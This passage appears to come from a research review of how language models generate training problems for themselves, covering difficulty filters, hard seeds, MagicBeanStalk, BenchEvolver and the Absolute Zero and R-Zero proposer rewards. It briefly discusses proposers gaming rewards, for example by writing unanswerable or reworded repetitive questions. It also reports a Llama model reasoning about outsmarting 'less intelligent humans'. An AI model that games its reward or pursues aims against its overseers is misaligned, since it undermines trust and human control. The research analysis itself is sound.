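Across all 19 models, the correlation between the two ratings is about 0.6, so solving ability seems to help with writing. There were exceptions: Grok 4.20 was a good solver but wrote the easiest problems, and the worst solver ranked eighth as an author. The ratings don't measure whether a model's problems would be good training material for that same model, because no model attempted its own problems.

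### Long problems and poor judges of difficulty

To make a problem harder, a model often adds conditions. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the original problem is to count the subsequences of a list that have an odd sum. After two revisions, a subsequence has to satisfy five conditions: its sum must be odd, leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, and leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, and its length must be even and leave remainder 2 when divided by 4. This is much simpler than it looks, because the three conditions on the sum are equivalent to leaving remainder 7 when divided by 30, and the even-length condition is redundant. The pipeline's difficulty check rated this version no harder than the previous one, which had three conditions. The next revision was so restrictive that for short lists the answer would almost always be zero.

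Jiang and colleagues give an example of a generated problem in which a company chooses projects in nine categories at minimum cost, subject to ten constraints. Three of the constraints each require at least one project from a separate group of categories, and the other seven set upper limits. The cheapest options in the three groups cost 2, 3 and 4, so the total has to be at least 9. Choosing just those three projects breaks none of the upper limits, so the seven limits don't affect the answer. The solver still has to turn a long story into equations, which is the skill Jiang and colleagues want to train, but the optimization is trivial.

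These examples show that a longer problem isn't necessarily harder, but they don't show that models regularly confuse length with difficulty. Testing that would require comparing a model's difficulty ratings for short and long versions of the same problem.

The evidence that models judge difficulty badly is stronger, at least for older models. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify 1,825 problems from the programming site LeetCode as Easy, Medium or Hard. Its labels matched the site's on 37.75% of the problems. The researchers then had GPT-4o write 385 new Hard problems based on 21 existing ones, and later asked it to classify them.

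| GPT-4o's label | 385 real Hard problems | 385 problems it wrote as Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 321 | 0 |
| Medium | 43 | 384 |
| Hard | 21 | 1 |

No solver attempted GPT-4o's "hard" problems, so the study doesn't establish how hard they were, and the right-hand column doesn't prove that they were too easy. GPT-4o rated them as harder than the real Hard problems, but it called 83% of the real ones Easy. It is far more likely that GPT-4o badly misjudged the real problems than that its own were remarkably difficult. The test was also somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because Tabib and Deedar removed the numerical limits on input size from the problem descriptions, and these limits are an important clue to difficulty.

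Models may contain better information about difficulty than their ratings suggest. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that a simple linear calculation on a model's internal activity can recover human difficulty ratings well, but ratings produced by language models much less well. During reinforcement learning, the signal for human ratings grew stronger while the signal for model ratings weakened.

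Models are no better at judging quality. Zhou and colleagues found that ratings of generated problems by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, barely correlated with those of human experts (0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty). The experts agreed with each other fairly well (0.71), and so did o3 and GPT-4o (0.72), so having several models vote would not have fixed the problem.

Because generators judge difficulty poorly, they can't reliably correct the skew toward easy problems by rating their own drafts and keeping the ones they consider hard. Running the solver several times on each draft takes more compute, but it measures difficulty directly. Poor judgement doesn't by itself explain the skew, since a bad judge could underestimate difficulty as easily as overestimate it.

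### How filters remove the hard problems

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 draft problems, 600 easy and 400 hard (all numbers here are invented). Of the easy drafts, 95% are valid, compared with 60% of the hard ones. A filter rejects all the invalid drafts, then has a model attempt each remaining problem several times and keeps the problem only if enough of the answers agree. Valid easy problems pass this agreement check 95% of the time, and valid hard ones pass 20% of the time.

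| Stage | Easy | Hard | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Valid | 570 | 240 | 30% |
| Valid and passed the agreement check | about 542 | 48 | 8% |

The generator wrote many hard problems, but few reached the final set, so judging by that set alone would underestimate the generator's ability to write them. The agreement check caused most of this loss by throwing out 192 hard problems that had nothing wrong with them.

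A pass rate of 20% is realistic for a moderately hard problem. Suppose that the solver itself makes eight attempts and at least four have to give the correct answer. The chance of passing depends on the solve rate as follows:

| Solve rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | nearly 100% |
| 0.7 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |

Among the problems a solver can learn from, an agreement check removes many of medium difficulty and nearly all of the hardest. Some hard problems still pass because the solver repeatedly makes the same mistake, but those enter the pool with a wrong answer.

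Using a stronger model for the check reduces this loss. Liang and colleagues require at least half of the answers to agree, but in most of their experiments those answers come from specialized reasoning models, not the solver. They also tried having one 14-billion-parameter model write, check and solve the problems. Its average over eight benchmarks rose only from 56.6 to 57.8, and its average accuracy on the two AIME competitions fell from about 22% to 20% and 18%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the original training data already suited AIME unusually well, and also suspect that the model's own problems weren't complex enough. Using the same model for the agreement check could have contributed to that, although they didn't test this.

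Peng and colleagues observed this loss in their own filter, which uses another model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each problem can be solved. Three experts with PhDs examined 200 accepted and rejected problems and found that 82% of the accepted ones were sound and 90% of the rejected ones deserved rejection. The other 10% of rejected problems were good but too hard for Qwen3-32B, which had labelled them unsolvable. In the invented example, more than half of the rejected drafts were valid. Asking a model whether a problem is solvable may therefore waste fewer good problems than requiring it to find the answer consistently, but nearly a fifth of the problems that Peng and colleagues accepted were flawed.

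Losing the hardest problems matters even if many of their answers are wrong. Havrilla and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on sets of about 33,000 problems each. For each problem, they used one of the model's own solutions that matched the generator's answer. Training on a set with an average solve rate of about 0.2 led to test accuracy more than 2.5 points higher than training on a set averaging 0.8, although the harder set probably contained more wrong answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, however, and wrong answers may do more harm in reinforcement learning.

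### When the solver outgrows the generator

Even a well-chosen set of problems becomes easy as the solver improves. Researchers have demonstrated this cause more clearly than the others because they can test it by freezing the proposer while the solver trains. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer writes questions that the solver must answer by searching for information. With a frozen proposer, the solver's average reward soon levelled off near 0.9, much as in Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment. When both roles trained, the solver's reward rose at first and then fell slightly, but it did better on the final tests than with a frozen proposer.

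Liang and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with 40,000 additional problems that were simple, medium or hard for it at the start. The simple problems produced the fastest improvement, but it soon stopped. The medium and hard problems took longer to learn, but the model kept improving for longer, especially with the hard ones.

Training the proposer can keep the problems from becoming too easy. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined 800 questions from different points in a run of Absolute Zero. Two models answered each question eight times, and the questions from later in training were harder. Incorrect reference answers can't explain this result, because every reference answer comes from running the Python program in the question.

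## What changes when the generator starts from hard problems?

Starting the generator from seed problems that the solver can't yet solve makes the new problems harder and directs them at skills the solver lacks. It doesn't ensure that the new problems are correct or differ much from the seeds, and usually fewer of the seeds yield a usable problem.

A problem that the solver always fails adds nothing to an RLVR update, but its solution shows which steps the solver is missing. To test how useful that information is, Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight rollouts. Stronger models solved each problem and wrote a simpler one that needed some of the same steps. When gpt-oss-120b saw the simpler problem and its solution first, it solved 78 of the 98 hard problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Its weights had not changed, so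 it must have been able to carry out many of the missing steps after seeing an example.

### What a pool of failed problems contains

The simplest way to find hard seeds is to run the solver several times on each problem and keep the ones it always fails. But some of those failures are bad luck, especially with only a few rollouts:

| True solve rate | Chance of failing all 8 | Chance of failing all 32 |
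|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | nearly 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% |

The number of lucky failures in the pool depends on how many problems of each kind the collection contains. Lu and colleagues measured it directly by taking about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times out of eight and giving the unchanged model eight more attempts at each. It solved 9.5% of them at least once, and 1.7% of all the new attempts were correct. Most of this pool really was hard, at least under the length limit they used.

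Problems that the model failed only by chance do little harm as seeds, but they can make training look more effective than it is. After training on problems that MagicBeanStalk generated from these seeds, the model solved 25% of the original 1,250 at least once in eight attempts. The untrained model solved 9.5% on a second try, so training accounts for only 15.5 points of the 25%.

Other failures occur because the solver runs out of tokens, as gpt-oss-120b often did with a limit of 16,000. For the 98 problems in the experiment above, Lu and colleagues required that every failed attempt had finished. They describe the larger pool only by its score at 16,000 tokens, so some of its problems may just need long answers.

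Wrong answer keys are a bigger danger, because a solver that answers those problems correctly is marked wrong every time. Suppose a collection has 10,000 problems, of which 200 have a wrong key and another 600 are too hard for the solver (these numbers are invented). The solver fails all 800, and these become the hard pool, so the share of problems with a wrong key rises from 2% in the collection to 25% in the pool.

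Studies disagree about how much wrong answers matter in training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with measurable losses at 20–30%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on marking errors, reports a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers are wrong and 9.8 points when all of them are. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found little loss in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. A Qwen model tolerated 70% on mathematics, while a Llama model got worse at 50%. That tolerance may not apply to a hard pool, because the study placed wrong answers on random problems, while those in a hard pool fall on problems where the solver rarely earns a correct reward.

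MagicBeanStalk guards against wrong answer keys by keeping a seed problem only if a stronger model reaches the stored answer. This also discards valid problems that are too hard for the stronger models. In a test on 100 hard seeds with four attempts each, a mixed group of these models reached the stored answer on 71.5%, compared with 63% for the best single model. The test can't show whether the remaining seeds had wrong keys or were too hard.

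### Training a generator on hard problems

*ScaleDiff* (Pei, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies difficult problems without repeated rollouts. It uses AdaptThink, a model trained to skip its written reasoning on problems where skipping doesn't reduce accuracy. The first token of AdaptThink's response shows whether it will reason, so generating that token is enough to label a problem simple or difficult. AdaptThink labelled 192,000 of 558,000 mathematics problems as difficult.

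To check whether the label was useful, Pei and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to different sets of 192,000 problems. The copy trained on the difficult set averaged 56.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.3 for a random set and 45.1 for a simple set. Training on the full collection raised the average to 59.2, so the simple problems still helped.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on the difficult problems, using only the problem statements. The generator learned to continue a blank request with text that resembled those statements, so it needed no seed problem or elaborate prompt. AdaptThink classified about 88% of its output as difficult. But AdaptThink also chose the training examples, so the figure may be high because the generator learned to imitate whatever features AdaptThink responds to.

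The results of training on the generated problems are better evidence. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the one being trained, wrote one solution for each problem. With 192,000 generated problems in every case, the average scores were:

| How the generated set was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generator trained on difficult problems, output filtered | 58.4 |
| Generator trained on difficult problems, no filter | 55.3 |
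| Generator trained on all problems, no filter | 50.4 |

Choosing hard examples for the generator therefore added about five points. But the new problems were no better than the old ones. Training on Qwen3-8B's solutions to the original difficult problems scored 55.6, almost the same as training on the unfiltered generated set. The generator helped by supplying more problems. Pei and colleagues combined 1.15 million generated problems with the original collection and raised the average from 59.2 to 65.9, which is still below Qwen3-8B's own 68.9.

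The filter removed about 43% of the generated problems. It discarded repetitive or unfinished solutions and any problem on which the untrained 7-billion-parameter model already agreed with Qwen3-8B. The second rule removes easy problems but keeps every problem that Qwen3-8B got wrong and the smaller model got right. Pei and colleagues did not check whether the problems were solvable or the answers correct. They argue that varied reasoning can help even when it leads to a wrong answer, but this is more plausible for imitation than for RLVR.

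### Changing the solution before the problem

*BenchEvolver* (2026) reverses the usual order of writing programming problems. A model first changes a working solution into one for a harder task, then writes the problem that the new solution solves. Because the solution comes first, the generator can't write a problem and then fail to solve it.

In one of the seeds, the solver gets a list of numbers and must count the other lists that have the same differences between neighbours and stay within given limits. Every such list is the original with the same constant added to each number. Each position allows a range of constants, and the solution is to find where the ranges overlap.

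The model replaced subtraction with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. A single starting value still determines the whole list, but the starting values that satisfy each limit no longer form one continuous range. A solver therefore can't just overlap the ranges and has to count the possibilities bit by bit. The model is instructed to make changes like this, which make the old algorithm inadequate, and not to lengthen the story or add awkward special cases.

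The model next writes a problem statement based on the new program, along with a generator of test inputs. Running the program on those inputs produces the expected outputs. To check that the statement and program describe the same task, a model that sees only the statement writes a slow but simple solution, and another model call predicts the sample outputs directly from the statement. If the program, the simple solution and the predicted outputs disagree, the system can make up to three repairs before it discards the problem.

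Finally, a group of target models attempts the problem four times each, and the system accepts it only if they do clearly worse on it than on the seed. A judge model also rejects near-copies and problems made artificially hard. An accepted problem becomes the starting point for the next change, and a record of earlier successes and failures helps the generator avoid ideas it has already tried.

The researchers tested this on problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming tasks. The table gives the share of seeds that led to at least one accepted problem.

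| Model and method | Easy seeds | Medium seeds | Hard seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, statement first | 55% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, solution first | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, solution first | 82% | 61% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, solution first | 64% | 65% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, solution first, stronger targets | 80% | 90% | 60% |

Hard seeds had the lowest yield in four of the five rows, but each cell has only 20 to 23 seeds (10 in the last row). "Hard" is LiveCodeBench's label, and the target models could already solve most of the problems with that label. The table therefore shows how well the method works on complicated problems, but not on problems that the solver fails.

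Writing the solution first helped at every level. It also raised the share of accepted problems that passed a later validity check by Claude Opus 4.7, from 79.3% to 97.7%. Separately, six expert competitors who didn't know which problems were the seeds rated the new problems harder and more novel than the seeds. Their median difficulty estimate on the Codeforces scale was 1125 for the seeds and 2100 for the new problems.

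In the training experiment, gpt-oss-20b both wrote and solved the problems. The researchers started with 880 older LiveCodeBench problems and used only those the model had solved in all five attempts as seeds for new ones. They kept a new problem if the model solved it at least once but less often than its seed, which left 586 problems from 404 seeds.

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | New problems by Gemini 3 Flash |
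|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 seeds | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 generated | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

These gains didn't depend on a stronger model, so this is one of the better demonstrations of a model improving by training on problems it wrote. But the advantage over training on the seeds is only a few points, on tests of 80, 96 and 35 problems. The scores are averages over two runs, taken at the point in each run where the model did best on the test itself. The comparison also favours the generated problems, because the model already solved at least 404 of the 880 seeds every time and could learn little from them. A fairer comparison would have trained on only the seeds the model sometimes failed.

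*FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) also changed existing programming problems, but into open-ended ones with no known best answer. For example, a standard method quickly finds the cheapest network that connects a set of points. If each point may have only a few connections, the problem becomes intractable for large inputs, and programs are judged by how close they get to the cheapest network. GPT-5.4 made the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten solutions to each new problem, and the system preferred problems whose solutions used different strategies. Other agents then built the tests and scoring programs, but they produced a working set for only 10% of the candidates that reached this stage.

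He and colleagues compared training on 200 of these problems with training on 200 problems from the collection that had supplied the seeds. On FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended programming tasks scored from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Training problems | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 7.70 |
| 200 from the seed collection | 5.38 | 11.20 |
| 200 open-ended problems | 10.62 | 19.82 |

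The new problems were clearly better preparation for this test, but they also shared its format and gave partial scores, whereas the seeds were pass-or-fail. The seeds were a random sample of competition problems, not ones the solvers had failed, so the result shows the value of changing the type of problem but provides little evidence about hard seeds. Filtering the new problems did matter, since the 9-billion-parameter model reached only 8.57 without it.

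### Taking a hard problem apart

MagicBeanStalk does start from the solver's own failures. An invented example shows what it does. Suppose that the seed asks for the remainder when $2^{100}$ is divided by 35. A direct variant might ask for the remainder of $2^{103}$, which is the same problem with a new number. Lu and colleagues take a longer route:

1. **Solve the seed.** A group of strong models attempts it, and the system keeps a solution that reaches the stored answer. Here the powers of 2 repeat in a cycle when divided by 7 and in another when divided by 5. The remainders are 2 and 1, and the only number below 35 that fits both is 16.
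2. **Split it.** A strong model writes two or three easier problems that teach the necessary skills. One might ask for the remainder of $2^{100}$ on division by 7, and another for a number below 35 that leaves remainder 2 on division by 7 and 1 on division by 5. The system can split these again, up to three levels deep.
3. **Test the split.** Weaker models that struggled with the original problem see the easier ones with their solutions and try again. The system keeps the split only if at least one of these models improves.
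4. **Write harder versions of the smallest problems.** The first might become: for how many $n$ from 1 to 100 does $3^n$ leave remainder 4 on division by 11? This happens whenever $n$ leaves remainder 4 on division by 5. The second might ask how many $n$ up to 100 leave remainder 4 on division by 5 and 1 on division by 6.
5. **Combine them.** A strong model joins the new pieces in the way that the old pieces formed the seed. The result might be: for how many $n$ from 1 to 100 does $3^n$ leave remainder 4 on division by 11 and remainder 3 on division by 7? The answer is 3, for $n$ = 19, 49 and 79.
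6. **Check the difficulty.** The solver attempts the finished problem eight times. The system keeps it if between one and seven attempts succeed and at least one correct attempt finishes within the token limit.

The new problem needs the same two ideas as the seed, finding cycles and combining remainders, but changing the numbers in the seed wouldn't produce it.

The test in step 3 is strict. In one sample, strong models had confirmed the answers in 22 splits, but only 6 of those splits helped a weaker model solve the original problem. Step 4 explicitly calls for harder versions because the strong models otherwise tended to write easy paraphrases. This instruction raised the share of seeds that led to a usable problem from one in ten to three in ten, but the sample is too small to prove much.

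### Variants, seeds and decomposition compared

The main experiment compared three training sets from the same 2,195 seeds, which were a mixture of hard and learnable problems. One set was the seeds themselves. For another, a strong model saw each seed with its solution and wrote new problems that tested the same skills, and the researchers kept about the same number of learnable ones. The last was a set of the same size from MagicBeanStalk. Each copy of gpt-oss-120b trained for one pass through its set, and the test was the average over four high-school competitions:

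| Training set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct variants of the seeds | 63.9% |
| The seeds | 65.3% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.2% |

Direct variants were no better than the seed problems they came from, even though every variant was learnable and some of the seeds were not. The gap between them is fewer than two of the roughly 120 problems in these competitions and could easily be chance. MagicBeanStalk did better than both, beating the seeds by about five problems, but Lu and colleagues report only one run of each kind, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

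In a longer run, MagicBeanStalk raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. Direct variants reached 66.8%, and the learnable part of the original collection reached 67.0%. The same generated problems raised another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 72.4% to 77.9%, although nobody had adjusted them to that model's abilities.

Much of the 8.6-point gain seems to come from learning to finish within the token limit, as with training on the learnable part of the original collection. With a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000, the trained model was only 1.5 points ahead of the untrained one, though the model trained on direct variants lost its lead entirely. MagicBeanStalk probably also taught the model something about hard problems besides brevity, because its advantage at 32,000 tokens was much larger on the set of 47 very hard competition problems. The model trained with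 it got 27.1% of those correct, compared with 16.2% for the untrained model and 20.6% for the one trained on variants.

Lu and colleagues attribute the direct variants' poor results to shallowness. They had GPT-5.6 rate 300 pairs of generated mathematics problems, each containing one direct variant and one MagicBeanStalk problem, without telling it which was which. It scored each problem from 1 to 5 on whether it kept the seed's essential reasoning and on whether it was genuinely new. 3.0% of the direct variants scored at least 4 on both, compared with 19.7% of MagicBeanStalk's problems. In finance the figures were 17% and 86%. The two problems in a pair had the same number of correct rollouts, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. But the result depends on a model's judgment of novelty, and earlier models' ratings barely agreed with those of human experts.

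The methods also differ in how often a hard seed yields a learnable problem. Of the 1,250 seeds that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts, direct prompting produced at least one learnable problem for 43.8% and MagicBeanStalk for 74.7%. This advantage is less convincing because MagicBeanStalk spends far more computation on each seed. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the methods on 64 seeds, letting direct prompting keep trying until it had used slightly more tokens than MagicBeanStalk. The table counts the seeds that led to a suitable problem.

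| | Direct, one try | Direct, equal budget | MagicBeanStalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems examined | 64 | 387 | 64 |
| Keeps the seed's reasoning | 48 | 61 | 52 |
| New | 17 | 29 | 45 |
| Learnable | 32 | 56 | 48 |
| All three in one problem | 3 | 13 | 28 |

With an equal budget, direct prompting found learnable problems for more seeds than MagicBeanStalk, so extra attempts can make up for its low yield. They only partly make up for its lack of novelty. The 13 and 28 in the last row are the best evidence that taking problems apart does something repeated prompting doesn't. Nobody trained a solver on the variants from the larger budget, so we don't know how much of the 69.2% they could have matched.

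The hard seeds and long procedure do not guarantee correct answers. When three leading models checked 150 of MagicBeanStalk's mathematics problems, at least two confirmed the problem and answer in 80% of cases, and all three rejected 8%. The true error rate probably lies between 8% and 20%, since these models can also make mistakes on hard problems.

### Do harder seeds produce harder problems?

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, looked at how seed difficulty relates to the output. Their proposer writes calculus problems. It receives an old function, turns it into a more complicated function $F$, and gives the derivative $f$ as the problem, so that the solver has to find $F$ from $f$. From the seed $-1/x$, for example, it produced

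$$\int \frac{\sin(\ln|x|) - \cos(\ln|x|)}{x^2}\,dx$$

by multiplying the seed by $\sin(\ln|x|)$ and differentiating. An algebra program checks the answer by differentiating $F$ again. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy if the check succeeds, and nothing if it fails, so it can't profit from broken problems.

Over the first 200 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 75.5%, and the solver's accuracy on them fell from 36.2% to 17.6%. The solver, a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained on the valid problems. Its accuracy on competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 45.4% after one round and 51.0% after three. Ordinary GRPO training reached 38.8%.

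Lai and colleagues grouped the valid problems from the end of the first round by how often the solver failed the seed. They measured complexity by counting the operations, variables and constants in each expression.

| Seeds | Number of seeds | Average size of new expression | Solver's accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (solver fails at most 10%) | 14 | 18.42 | 22.2% |
| Hard (solver fails at least 60%) | 12 | 31.64 | 7.3% |

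Hard seeds were clearly associated with longer and harder problems, but Lai and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, and it doesn't show that the seeds' difficulty was the cause. Hard seeds may simply be longer functions, which would have longer derivatives whatever the proposer did. The 249 valid problems across all the seeds also included only 102 different ones.

Harder generated problems aren't necessarily better for training. A problem with a 22.2% solve rate gives a mix of successes and failures in 87% of groups of eight rollouts, compared with 45% for a problem with a 7.3% solve rate. These solve rates are averages that hide a lot of variation, but judging by them, the easy seeds could well have led to more learnable problems.

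For general mathematics, the same researchers chose easy seeds, which the solver got right at least 75% of the time. One seed asked how many divisors 6! has, and the new problem asked how many divisors of 10! are perfect squares. Training on such problems raised the solver's average from 56.8% to 69.0%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary GRPO. So a generator can produce harder problems from easy seeds, although the benefit over ordinary GRPO was small here.

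One of their showcase problems is a good example of how solver failure can mislead. The seed concerns a triangle with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ opposite the angles $A$, $B$ and $C$. It gives the values of $\tan\frac{B-C}{2}\tan\frac{A}{2}$ and $\tan\frac{C-A}{2}\tan\frac{B}{2}$, and asks for $\tan\frac{A-B}{2}\tan\frac{C}{2}$. The new version asks the same question and adds the condition $a/13 = b/15$. But that condition already follows from the other two. It also makes the problem much easier, because the quantity in question equals

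$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} = \frac{13-15}{13+15} = -\frac{1}{14}$$

The untrained solver failed every sampled attempt at this version, so it counted as a challenging new problem.

### Who wrote the problems

These studies chose their seeds in very different ways, and in most of them a stronger model did some of the work.

| Study | Seeds | Writer | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Problems that AdaptThink labelled difficult | A trained 8B generator, with solutions by Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
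| *BenchEvolver*, training experiment | Problems the solver always got right | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b |
| He and colleagues | Random competition problems | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-9B and 27B |
| Lu and colleagues | Problems the solver failed, plus some learnable ones | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Lai and colleagues | Moderate integrals; easy general mathematics | Qwen3-4B, after imitating examples from a DeepSeek model | Qwen3-4B |

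In MagicBeanStalk, stronger models solved the seed problems, chose how to split them, and wrote the new problems and answers, although the solver never imitated their solutions. The results are evidence that hard seeds are useful when a capable model writes the problems. In the one experiment where a model wrote its own problems without such help, the seeds were problems it had already mastered. None of these experiments shows a model improving by working alone from problems it can't solve. Bailey and colleagues come closer in theorem proving, where the proposer starts from theorems the solver hasn't proved.

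## How is a model rewarded for writing better problems?

The proposer can learn from its results through the same kind of reinforcement learning that trains the solver, with a reward that depends on each problem's solve rate. Unlike choosing better seeds or filtering the drafts, this changes the proposer itself.

Developers want problems that improve the solver, but measuring that improvement directly would take a separate training run for each problem. Most systems instead use the solve rate, which takes less compute to measure. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) rewards its proposer with the negative of the solver's score, which in mathematics would reward unanswerable questions. The usual solution is to give no reward for problems that the solver always solves or never solves.

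### Two reward formulas

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues pay the proposer

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the measured solve rate. In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues pay

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - c\right)$$

where $c$ is a penalty for writing similar questions. With eight attempts and no repetition, the rewards are:

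| Correct attempts out of 8 | $p$ | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero pays most for problems the solver barely solves, and R-Zero pays most for coin-flips.

The Absolute Zero rule is less extreme in practice, because the solver often fails every attempt at a barely solvable problem, which then earns nothing. If the true solve rate is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest at a solve rate of about 0.26. A problem with a solve rate of 0.125 earns 0.53, only slightly more than the 0.50 for a problem solved half the time. With 16 attempts, the peak is at about 0.17.

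In R-Zero, $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, which also serves as the label, so it isn't really a solve rate. Suppose five of ten attempts answer 12, three answer 18 and two answer 24. The label is 12, $p$ is 0.5, and the proposer earns the full reward even if the correct answer is 18. $p$ also can't be 0, because at least one attempt always matches the most common answer. Ten different answers give $p = 0.1$ and a reward of 0.2. Foster and colleagues' unlearnable question about a coin flip would earn close to the maximum.

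Huang and colleagues justify aiming for 0.5 with a result that the solver's distance from an ideal solver is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. In that result, $p$ is the true solve rate, and agreement is only a proxy for it.

Which rule is better should depend on how reliable the answers are. The $1-p$ rule also gives a high reward to problems that are rarely solved because the stored answer is wrong. This is a reasonable risk in Absolute Zero, where the answers come from running programs.

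### Three kinds of code task

Absolute Zero uses each program in up to three ways. An example is the toy program that turned [5, 2, 7, 1] into 36 by alternately adding and subtracting the numbers, then multiplying the result by the list's length.

- **Deduction:** the solver has to predict 36 from the program and the input, as in the toy example.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output 36 and has to find an input that produces it. The verifier runs the program on the solver's input, so [36] is as good an answer as the original list.
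- **Induction:** the solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Its program must also work on pairs it hasn't seen, which stops it from just listing the ones it was shown.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. For induction, it gets a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. A proposal that fails validation counts as a formatting error and earns −1, so a trivial program, which earns 0, scores higher than a broken one.

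One model both writes and solves the problems. Its training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role (writer or solver) and kind of task, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem. A correct answer to a problem the model has mastered therefore still changes the weights, but these changes cancel out on average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

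Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a general one and one specialized for code, and compared them with models that other groups had trained on human-written problems. The best comparisons are between models with the same starting point:

| Starting model | Training | Human-written problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
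| General | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 (code) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Absolute Zero reports that its best model beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6, but the two were trained from different starting models. Among models that started from general Qwen2.5-7B, the one trained on human-written mathematics problems scored 1.8 points higher than Absolute Zero's.

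The improvement in mathematics is more impressive, because every practice task was about code. The coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, while the same starting model gained 4.6 from AceCoder's training on human-written programming problems. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly, since the starting models had no training in following instructions. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer trained to follow instructions already averaged 46.7, about the same as the general model after Absolute Zero.

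Larger models gained more, with the average rising 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coder model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written mathematics problems. It once wrote, while reasoning, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues cite this as a reason for human oversight of such systems, though a single odd passage is weak evidence of any real aim.

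Zhao and colleagues call their setting "zero data" because nobody supplies training problems. The system still needs a Python interpreter, a model that has already learned to program from human text, and people to design the three kinds of task.

### Two copies of one model

R-Zero trains its two copies of one model in turn, each time keeping the other fixed. One round works like this:

1. The proposer trains for five steps. Its prompt asks for a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and the current solver attempts each question ten times to determine the reward.
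2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times.
3. A gate keeps the questions on which between three and seven answers agree with the most common one.
4. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, with the most common answer as the label.

The prompt also asks the proposer for an answer, but the training uses the solver's majority vote.

The repetition penalty groups questions that share a lot of wording and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.25. A proposer could still avoid the penalty by writing the same kind of problem in different words or by repeating itself in the next batch.

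Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on two Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with extra training. As a baseline, they trained each solver on questions from an untrained proposer. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

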